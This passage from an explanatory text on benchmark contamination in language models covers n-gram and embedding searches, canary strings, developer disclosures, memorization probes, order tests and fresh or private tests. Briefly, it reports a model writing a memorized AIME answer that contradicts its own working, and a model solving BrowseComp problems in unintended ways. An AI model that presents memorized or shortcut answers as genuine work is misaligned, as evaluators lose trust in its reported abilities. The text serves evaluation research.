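Take the pipe problem again: "One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 4. How long do they need together?" It has 20 words, which make 18 sequences of three words, 13 of eight and one of twenty. Suppose the training data contains these four texts:

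- an exact copy
- an edited copy, with "a second" in place of "another"
- a paraphrase: "Two taps feed a cistern. The first would need 6 hours alone, the second 4. Find the time with both open."
- an unrelated question: "Two cakes are in the oven. How long do they need?"

| Training text | Shared 3-word sequences | Shared 8-word sequences | Shared 20-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 18 of 18 | 13 of 13 | 1 of 1 |
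| Edited copy | 15 of 18 | 5 of 13 | 0 of 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated question | 3 of 18 | 0 | 0 |

Changing one word breaks every sequence that contains it, so searches for long sequences miss even lightly edited copies. Searches for short sequences catch more of these copies but also match stock phrases, and no sequence length finds paraphrases.

Whether a check detects the edited copy also depends on the threshold. The copy shares 38% of the question's 8-word sequences, so a rule that flags anything above 30% would detect it, but a 40% threshold would miss it. The 70% rule that Kocyigit and colleagues used for their translation data would also miss it, because the longest match covers only half of the text.

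*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* shows how much the rule can matter for a real benchmark. In March 2026, its researchers took 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and searched the web for each one as a substitute for searching the training data. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its 8-grams appeared in the search results together with the correct answer. That rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. A further 40.7% shared some wording with the results, so the loosest rule would have flagged more than half. The rates for single subjects are very uncertain because each is based on nine questions, and the highest rate, 66.7% for philosophy, represents six of the nine.

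In 2024, a group that included a different Singh from the one behind *LeakScale* proposed a method called ConTAM for choosing between such rules. As Singh describes it, the group judged a measure of overlap by whether models benefit from the examples it flags. The simplest version compares a model's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

An invented example shows what the threshold does to this comparison. A benchmark has 1,000 equally difficult questions, of which 100 leaked. A model gets 90% of the leaked questions right and 60% of the others, so its overall score is 63% and the true inflation is 3 points. The estimate in the last column is the overall score minus the score on unflagged questions:

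| Rule | Questions flagged | Accuracy on flagged | Accuracy on unflagged | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20, all leaked | 90% | 62.4% | 0.6 points |
| Perfect | the 100 leaked | 90% | 60% | 3 points |
| Loose | 500, including all the leaked | 66% | 60% | 3 points |

The strict rule leaves 80 leaked questions in the supposedly clean group, which raises that group's score and hides most of the inflation. The loose rule gives the right estimate here, but only because the questions are equally difficult. It also leaves half of the questions to measure clean performance, which makes the estimate noisier.

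### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, a developer can compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures the similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The cistern problem should score high against the pipe problem even though they share no three-word sequence.

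A pipe problem with different numbers would also score high, and so might a lesson on filling tanks. A high similarity score therefore only identifies a candidate, and a person or another model has to decide whether the passage gives the answer away. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data this way. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every passage in the training data needs its own embedding.

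### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can make the search easier by marking their files with a canary string, a long, arbitrary sequence of characters indicating that developers should leave a document out of training. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022. Other benchmarks adopted its string or added their own.

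The method depends on the string staying with the question. Someone who copies a problem to a homework forum will probably leave out the string, and a filter that searches for the string will miss the copy.

A canary string can also serve as a test of the model itself. Nobody can guess a random string of that length, so a model that reproduces it must have trained on a text containing it. According to the post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the string, and so can the newer Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But this does not show that the models trained on test questions, because people also include the string in blog posts about evaluation.

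The explanation for Gemini is simple. The post reports that Google chooses not to filter on canary strings and instead removes documents that contain the benchmark questions. The post describes this as the weaker method, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger because it also works on copies without the string. Question matching finds a question copied to a forum without the string, while the string can identify a discussion or a model's worked answer that never repeats the question. The commenter would use both, which seems right because searching for a fixed string takes very little compute.

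The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling, because Anthropic says it does filter on these strings. Anthropic has not publicly explained how one got through.

### What developers have disclosed

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the report that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic describes three filters:

| Filter | What Anthropic removed | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
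| Exact matching | Documents with five or more exact question-and-answer pairs | A page with one leaked question |
| Approximate matching | Documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-token sequences with any test | Paraphrases and heavily edited copies |
| Canary strings | Documents, or groups of related documents, that contain one | Copies without the string |

The last column follows from the rules. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks and found low levels of contamination for many of them.

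Some test questions still got through, and Anthropic noticed because of a mistake the model made on one of them. The question, from the high-school mathematics contest AIME, asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768, then wrongly subtracted one. It added 27,903 and 32,768, which should give 60,671, but wrote 237, the correct answer to the question.

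The correct answer is 237, because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, but nothing in the model's working leads there. Anthropic investigated and found that the training data contained reworded AIME questions, official solutions, and answers written by other models. This is strong evidence because the search confirmed what the answer suggested. Finding the contamination also took some luck, because if the model had not made the mistake, its working would have led to 237 and nobody would have had a reason to look.

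Later disclosures are more about particular scores than about the training data. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic corrected a result on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, after an improved check found 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

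For Claude Mythos Preview, also released in 2026, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each of the new model's bug fixes with the official fix and estimate the probability that the new model had memorized it. According to *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the auditing model treats identical code and distinctive comments as evidence of memorization but discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The discount is sensible because small bugs often have only one natural fix, but it makes the result depend on the auditing model's judgment of what a competent programmer would write.

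Disclosures about contamination can leave out the number a reader needs most, the score without the suspect problems. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, a blog post, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 after excluding every problem with signs of memorization. The post criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither the list of excluded problems nor the resulting score. It adds that OpenAI raised the issue of memorization when it released GPT-5.5 but did not say whether its own model showed the same signs.

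Such gaps are common. Angulo and colleagues had 41 documents coded for what they disclose. About half came from seven organizations that release models or benchmarks, and the rest were evaluation papers. None of the documents addressed all five types of contamination in the study.

### Asking the model to fill in the test

An outsider who can only exchange text with a model can give it part of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model continues with the exact names, numbers and answer options of the original, it has almost certainly trained on that text. OpenAI found something similar in February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official fixes without looking them up.

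A model's failure to complete a test question is much weaker evidence about contamination than success is, because a model that hasn't memorized the question well enough to recite it can still have memorized enough to pick the right option.

A second probe hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The evaluator gives the model the question, the remaining options and the correct answer, then asks for the missing text. Knowledge of the subject helps a model find the correct answer, but it doesn't help much in guessing the exact wording of a wrong one, because many are possible. A model that reproduces the hidden option exactly was probably trained on it.

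The researchers behind *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* ran this probe on six models with the same 513 MMLU questions. In a separate probe, they blanked out the longest content word of each question. They flagged a question if the model recovered at least half of the tokens in the hidden option or the exact missing word:

| Model | Hidden option, exact | Missing word, exact | Hidden option, at least half | Flagged by either |
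|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

On average, the models triggered a flag on 72.5% of the questions, and the researchers conclude that the models have memorized most of MMLU. The figure almost certainly overstates memorization. Most of the flags come from filling in a missing word, which can often be guessed from context. Someone who has never seen the test can complete "plants make sugar from sunlight by ____". Hidden answer options can be guessable too. If the other three are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is clearly "false, false".

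The researchers compared their results with random guessing, but they needed to compare them with results from the same probes on similar questions written after the models' training. Only the excess over that baseline would point to memory. The science and mathematics questions had the highest rate, as they did in the web search, but options in those subjects are often numbers or formulas that follow a pattern, so they may be easier to guess.

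DeepSeek-R1 recovered at least half of the hidden option far more often than any other model, but never produced an exact option or an exact missing word. The researchers suggest that it stores the ideas in the test without the wording. A formatting problem would be a simpler explanation. If the model wrapped every answer in extra text, exact matches would fail and partial matches would be common. This could also explain why it answered only 29% of a separate set of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing.

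The first column is the most informative. Five models reproduced 13% to 21% of the hidden wrong options word for word. Some of these matches will be lucky guesses, but it is hard to believe that all of them are.

The researchers also reworded 100 other questions. When the new version referred to its topic only indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across the models, but their breakdown of the same results by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points. The two averages should nearly agree, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

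### Unusually probable text

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can look for signs that a model trained on test questions without asking it to recite them. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the texts it trains on, so a test question in the training data should get a higher probability than one that wasn't.

The average probability is a poor guide, because most words in any sentence are easy to predict. Min-K%, a method from 2023, uses only the least probable tokens. Unseen text usually contains a few that the model did not expect, such as an unusual name or number, and training on the text makes those more probable. Suppose a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so the score is the average log probability of the two least probable tokens:

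| | Two lowest probabilities | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question seen in training | 0.2 and 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Question not seen | 0.001 and 0.01 | −5.8 |

A score close to zero suggests exposure, but a text can be predictable for other reasons. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, point out that models can easily predict many texts they never trained on. Similarly, if a newly written history question quotes a famous passage, such as the opening of the Declaration of Independence, most of its tokens will be highly probable even though the question was never in the training data.

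Researchers increasingly test whole datasets because a single question gives a weak and noisy signal. A thousand questions together can show a clear difference from a thousand that the model has certainly not seen, but the two sets must match in everything except exposure.

### The order test

In 2024, Oren and colleagues found a way to get a matched comparison from the benchmark itself. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that never trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. Training on the file may teach a model which question follows which, and so raise the probability it assigns to that order.

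The evaluator joins the questions in their published order and calculates the log probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Then the evaluator shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation for each order. The questions themselves are the same every time, so their difficulty and fame cannot cause a difference. If *b* of *N* shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, then

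*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *N*)

When none of 99 shuffles beats the published order, *p* is 1/100 = 0.01. A model not trained on that order would give a result this extreme at most 1% of the time. Singh notes that the test gives an exact guarantee, as few other probes do.

The *p*-value is not the probability that the model is clean, though it is easy to misread that way. Suppose an auditor tests 200 combinations of model and benchmark, 10 of them contaminated, and treats any *p* below 0.05 as a positive. Of the 190 clean combinations, 9 or 10 will test positive by chance. If the test catches half of the contaminated ones, the auditor gets about 15 positives, roughly two thirds of them false.

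The guarantee also requires the published order to be arbitrary. If the makers sorted the questions by topic, each question makes the next one easier to predict, and even an uncontaminated model will assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders. The test can detect only training on the file, or a large part of it, in its published order. A model trained on the same questions from separate forum posts would pass, as would one whose developer had shuffled the file before training.

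### How often the probes are right

Zarzecki and colleagues tested three newer methods on 25 models, including several whose training data is public, so that they could check the answers. Each method judges a whole dataset:

- LLM Dataset Inference combines several probability measures and tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model than a set of texts it has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but another model writes the comparison texts.
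- CoDeC shows the model one example from the dataset and checks whether this makes it more confident about another. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material and helps less, or even hurts, if the model already knows the dataset.

Only 201 of 335 results, or 60%, were correct. In one experiment, the researchers gave each method samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half of the comparisons used texts from the models' training data and half used held-out texts from the same sources:

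| Method | Trained-on sets detected, of 16 | Unseen sets cleared, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 | 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 | 12 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 0 |

CoDeC called every set contaminated, so it was right exactly half the time. It seems to detect familiarity with a type of text but not with the particular texts. That can still be useful for comparing models, which is how Zarzecki and colleagues suggest using it.

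LLM Dataset Inference did well because the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Outsiders rarely have such a matched set. The obvious substitute is another part of the same benchmark, such as its practice questions, but those often differ from the test questions in topic or difficulty. Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method gave false alarms in such cases.

A small *p*-value in such a test shows only that the model responds differently to the two sets, not why. BICEP2's 7-sigma result had the same weakness.

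*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, an invalid comparison, from a lack of statistical power, where the comparison is sound but too small. Suppose exposure shifts a question's score on some probe by half a standard deviation, and an auditor compares 500 suspect questions with 500 clean ones. If all the suspect questions leaked, the difference between the groups is about eight times its standard error, which is easy to detect. If only a tenth of them leaked, the average shift is a tenth as large, less than one standard error. The auditor would then need about 5,000 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, and many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

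Earlier reviews were also discouraging. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* examined 50 papers on detection and tested three of their common assumptions. On models' pretraining data, tests based on those assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing. Mathis (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, tried several methods on mathematics problems and found that none reliably separated contaminated problems from clean ones, even when combined. Mathis suspects that ordinary pretraining leaves much fainter traces than the deliberate fine-tuning used in many experiments.

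A 2026 review by Nourbakhsh and colleagues covered 55 studies. According to Landgrebe and Smith, it concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

### Later training can hide the traces

Most probability probes assume that a model remains more confident about the questions it has seen than about similar ones it hasn't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested whether this survives the training that turns a model into a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. (This is not the group that studied search agents.)

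Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to half of the questions from six benchmarks, then applied ten detection methods. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. The best method scored 89%, but it had access to the kind of data used in training, which an outsider would normally lack. Its score fell to 80% after the model was briefly trained with reinforcement learning on other problems. After somewhat more of this training, several simpler methods scored close to 50%.

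Most of the score inflation remained after the traces disappeared. Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model scored 8.8 points higher than its clean counterpart. Afterward, its lead was 5.0 points over a clean model given the same further training. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with a clean one that had not received that training. For a second model, from the Llama family, the lead over a clean model with the same training fell from 7.4 points to 6.3.

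Wang and colleagues trace the loss of evidence to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far one training step can change the model. By their analysis, clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions rise to match its confidence on seen ones. When they removed it, a simple probability method lost only about 2 points of accuracy instead of 14. Many developers use clipping for ordinary reasons, so they could erase the evidence without intending to.

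In a second experiment, researchers fine-tuned reasoning models on test questions with full solutions after the models' other training was complete. This raised one model's average score from 48% to 60%, yet almost every detection method did no better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same type, which left little difference to detect. A probe that looks for memorized questions will miss a model that has instead learned the benchmark's pattern, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with reworded puzzles.

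### From exposure to points

A negative result therefore depends on who searched, which method they used and how much access they had. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators report these details with the result and not present it as evidence that the training data is clean. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry is often "unknown", because questioning a model cannot prove that a test was absent from its training data.

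Positive results can establish that a model trained on a question, but not whether this changed its answer, as Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with single copies of a test showed.

The number of flagged questions does not by itself show how many points contamination added to a score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* estimates that contamination added 5.4 points to MMLU scores in science and mathematics. The researchers calculated this figure by multiplying the accuracy (74%) by the share of questions flagged in the web search (18.1%) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. They did not measure any gain, and the formula would give the same 5.4 points for a model that had scored 74% without ever seeing the questions.

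Comparing flagged with unflagged questions is better, because it uses the model's own answers, but it fails if the two groups differ in difficulty. Take a 1,000-question test with 200 flagged questions, on which a model scores 90%, compared with 70% on the rest. The overall score is 74%, so the simple estimate of the inflation is 4 points. The true value depends on how the model would have done on the flagged questions without having seen them:

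| Accuracy on the flagged questions without exposure | True inflation of the overall score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 points |
| 70% | 4 points |
| 85% | 1 point |
| 90% | none |

The last two rows are realistic, because standard textbook problems are both easier than average and more likely to be all over the web.

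## Retesting on questions the model cannot have seen

Testing a language model on new questions is the closest equivalent to observing at the second frequency that BICEP2 lacked. If leaked answers raised the model's score on the old test, the model should do worse on questions it cannot have seen.

A fresh test has a weakness that the second frequency did not have. The CMB signal stays the same from one frequency to the next, but nothing guarantees that a model of fixed ability will get the same score on two different sets of questions:

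old score − new score = inflation + effect of harder new questions

Suppose a model scores 85% on the old test and 78% on the new one. Contamination could have raised the old score by 7 points, or the new questions could be 7 points harder. The new questions could even be 3 points easier, if contamination raised the old score by 10. To find out, researchers have to give both tests to a group that cannot have seen the old questions, such as people, or models trained before the old test came out. Any difference in that group's scores must come from difficulty. The group should also resemble the model being tested, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

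### New problems in an old style

The best-known fresh test is GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This and a final quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then cut the set to 1,205 to make the answers about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

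The team used people and older models to check whether GSM1k was as hard as GSM8K. When people had to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes for each set, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

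These checks would have revealed a large difference in difficulty but not a small one. Assuming the two averages are independent, people's true rate on the new problems could be anywhere from about 12% lower to 26% higher. Models as old as GPT-2 solve so few word problems that a moderate difference would hardly affect their scores.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, barely changed. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) still cites a drop of up to 13%, but the final version of the GSM1k paper gives 8%.

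A fresh test can measure how much a model's GSM8K score is inflated, but a model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have removed the test questions only from its largest model's data. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

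The drop can have causes other than leaked questions. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives this number as r², which would imply a correlation of 0.6, but the analysis gives it as the correlation.) One model with a large drop assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few of the GSM8K questions, assigned the test questions a high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped.

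Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either practice would raise the GSM8K score by more than the underlying ability, even if no test questions leaked into the training data. Scores inflated this way would also drop on a fresh test. That is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it means the drop doesn't measure contamination alone.

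### Old problems with new numbers

A program can produce variants of existing problems much faster than people can write new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the distribution of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected the scores more than changing the names.

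Mirzadeh and colleagues offered contamination as one possible explanation. They also proposed a broader one, that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of the middle, at least 21 of 25 would land on the higher side only about once in 2,000 experiments. But the models' results are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If the original numbers happened to be easier, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it was contaminated.

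There is some reason to think the original questions were easier. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, from ICLR Blogposts, examines the one template that the paper prints in full, a question about a collection of toys. The original question has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original question.

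The post's writers measured how reliably two models add numbers of various sizes. From this they estimated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right:

| Model | With the template's numbers | With numbers closer to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, and its measured drop over all 100 templates was 5.9. One template isn't enough to show that the others have the same problem, but arithmetic errors could account for much of a drop that looks like evidence of memorization.

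Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new versions are larger overall. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one question are not independent. Only 8 models had a statistically significant drop. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop remained significant in 4. For 2 models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

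The other models may also have memorized some of the questions. A model that gets 80% of the 100 original questions right has a margin of error of about 8 points. Comparing each original with its own variants reduces the uncertainty, but a real drop of 2 or 3 points could still go undetected. The significant results are not very secure either. With 20 models and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. For 5 of the 8 models, the drop was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats that the researchers tried. The original format may have helped these models recall memorized solutions, or they may simply be sensitive to formatting.

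An edit can also change what a question means. Mirzadeh and colleagues made another set of variants by adding a clause that seemed relevant but should not affect the answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The team did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) recreated the experiment with 945 clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. The full set produced almost the same drop.

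GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant. In one of the clauses it rejected, three of a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers", which would reasonably change the player's total. On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most 2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The original questions may have been better than the recreated ones, but a model that uses the extra information may still be reasoning.

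Even well-made variants do not remove every advantage from earlier exposure. In the pipe example, a model that has learned from the original question to multiply the two times and divide by their sum can solve the problem with any numbers. Exposure then raises its score on the altered test too, so the drop between the two scores understates how much exposure inflated the original one.

### Questions from after the cutoff

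Evaluators can use questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, instead of writing or editing questions themselves. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records their dates, and MathArena tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. LiveBench draws on recent material in several subjects. If a model does well on problems from before its cutoff and worse on later ones, the earlier problems may have leaked into its training data.

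*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) added a check to this comparison by counting how often each problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on programming and mathematical puzzles from the sites Codeforces and Project Euler. Among problems released before the training cutoff of September 2021, the models did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Among problems released later, this association disappeared. If the models had done better on the popular problems only because they were easier, the association should have continued after the cutoff.

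However, the later problems had less time to spread across GitHub, and only 73 Project Euler problems came after the cutoff. Both facts would make any remaining association harder to detect.

Contests may also become harder over time, which lowers later scores without any contamination. Models with different cutoffs can help to separate the two explanations. In this invented example, one model's training data ends in June and the other's in December:

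| Cause of the drop | Model's cutoff | Spring problems | Autumn problems | Next spring's problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked problems | June | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaked problems | December | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Harder contests | June | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Harder contests | December | 70% | 60% | 50% |

With leaks, each model's score falls at its own cutoff. With harder contests, both scores fall together.

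A model's stated training cutoff is not always reliable. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* raises the possibility that additional training exposed GPT-3.5 to some of the problems released after its cutoff.

Results that show no drop in accuracy are even harder to interpret. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models showed no drop at their cutoffs, and their accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions from later papers.

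The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of papers from the same period and asked models to fill them in. This time the scores usually did fall after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three of the models. On a similar set of papers from an earlier study, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. LiveCodeBench had reported a clear drop at the cutoff for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite 400 of its problems so that each problem's original solution would still work, and the clear drop disappeared. Rewriting multiple-choice questions about news events reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

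To investigate why, the researchers used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and chose 40 papers that it had certainly been trained on. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for the fill-in questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the questions that a model had written from the same papers. Forty papers is a small sample, but the difference is large.

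A model can therefore have trained on the source of a question without showing any drop at its cutoff. A drop may still be evidence of contamination. If a model remembers the wording of old contest problems, rewriting them should remove its advantage, so the LiveCodeBench result is compatible with contamination. The result would be strong evidence of contamination if rewriting mainly lowered scores on the older problems. But in the *LeakScale* experiment, paraphrasing removed almost none of the advantage, so the effect of rewriting probably depends on how thoroughly the text changes and how well the model learned the original.

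Contamination cannot explain why models scored 2.2 points higher on papers they had not seen, so the later questions were probably easier. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results. Easier questions could hide a small amount of inflation when the change in difficulty is this large, and harder questions could produce a drop in scores that looks like inflation.

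### Tests that renew themselves

Dated questions lose their value once they enter newer models' training data, so some researchers are trying to automate their replacement. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for MMBench, a multiple-choice test for models that answer questions about images. The system analyzes the old test and searches the web for recent images suited to the same tasks. Other models then write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for finding the answer.

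To check a question, the system runs the plan with separate tools, such as an object detector or a text reader. A language model that cannot see the image then tries to answer the question from the tools' written output. The system keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one. An update produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for roughly $30. In samples checked by hand, 96% of the answers were correct.

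The new test roughly preserved the order of the six models, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was only 0.43 when the researchers compared scores on individual tasks. Six models are too few to show that updates generally preserve rankings, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not calibrate the new questions on people. About 4% of the answers in the key are wrong, so small differences between models, such as the top two scores of 83.10% and 83.04%, also mean little.

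Which models build the test may matter more. In one variant of the system, Qwen models took over describing the tasks and collecting the images. Five of the six tested models scored 2 to 3 points lower on the resulting test than on the first version, but Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2 points higher and rose from third place to first. One case cannot prove that a test favors the models that helped build it, but a shift of about 5 points relative to the others is as large as many estimates of contamination.

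The researchers also looked for signs of memorization. They measured how confident one model was in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases of them, assuming that a model is more confident about wording it has seen. The average difference was 0.0118 on the old test and 0.0060 on the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both were statistically significant.

The second figure is a useful baseline because the tested model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is older than the new questions and cannot have memorized them. Something else must make it slightly more confident about the original wording, perhaps the clumsiness of many paraphrases. If the same effect is present in the old test, it accounts for about half of the apparent memorization there. The fill-in probes of MMLU lacked this kind of baseline.

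### Private tests

An evaluator can also keep the questions secret and publish only the scores. This prevents direct contamination unless the questions leak, but testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Scale AI sent its GSM1k problems this way, assuming that developers do not normally train on such requests. As a precaution, it held back a few finished problems. If a model later did much better on the problems Scale AI had sent than on the held-back ones, that would suggest a leak.

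Al-Lawati and colleagues object that secrecy makes results hard for outsiders to verify and puts developers with less money at a disadvantage. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, propose a compromise in which the current questions remain secret but an independent body publishes how it writes, checks and replaces them. They describe how useful a question is for comparing the best models with a simple formula:

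usefulness = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 for a question with no exposure to 1 for one that is fully exposed. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. A question with *z* = 0.5 loses half its usefulness. But even a perfectly secret question, with *z* = 0, becomes useless once every leading model can solve it, because *c* has grown until θ − *c* is far below zero.

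This distinction helps interpret a result that seems to count against private tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores on it are close to the highest level reached so far and too similar to tell apart. Nearly half of the benchmarks were highly saturated, and private ones were no less saturated than public ones.

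The result is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all public benchmarks are saturated and secrecy has no effect, four private benchmarks would all be unsaturated by chance about one time in sixteen. Even that result, the most favorable possible for secrecy, would not have been convincing.

The classification also depends on how the researchers estimate uncertainty. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error (SE):

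saturation = exp(−(gap/SE)²)

To keep very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the usual standard error is about 1.1 points and the index is 0.03, which they would class as low saturation. Their adjustment raises the standard error to about 6 points and the index to 0.89, which is high. They found that removing the adjustment changed the ranking of benchmarks little but left only 18% of them in the same class.

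A private test can saturate without any contamination, simply because models have become good at the task. The study therefore gives no reason to think that secret questions leak as often as public ones, but it does suggest that secrecy alone will not keep a test useful for comparing the best models. Inflation is also hard to detect on a saturated test, since a model that scores 98% on both the old and the new questions has little room to show a difference.

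### Publishing a test in a form that models cannot learn from

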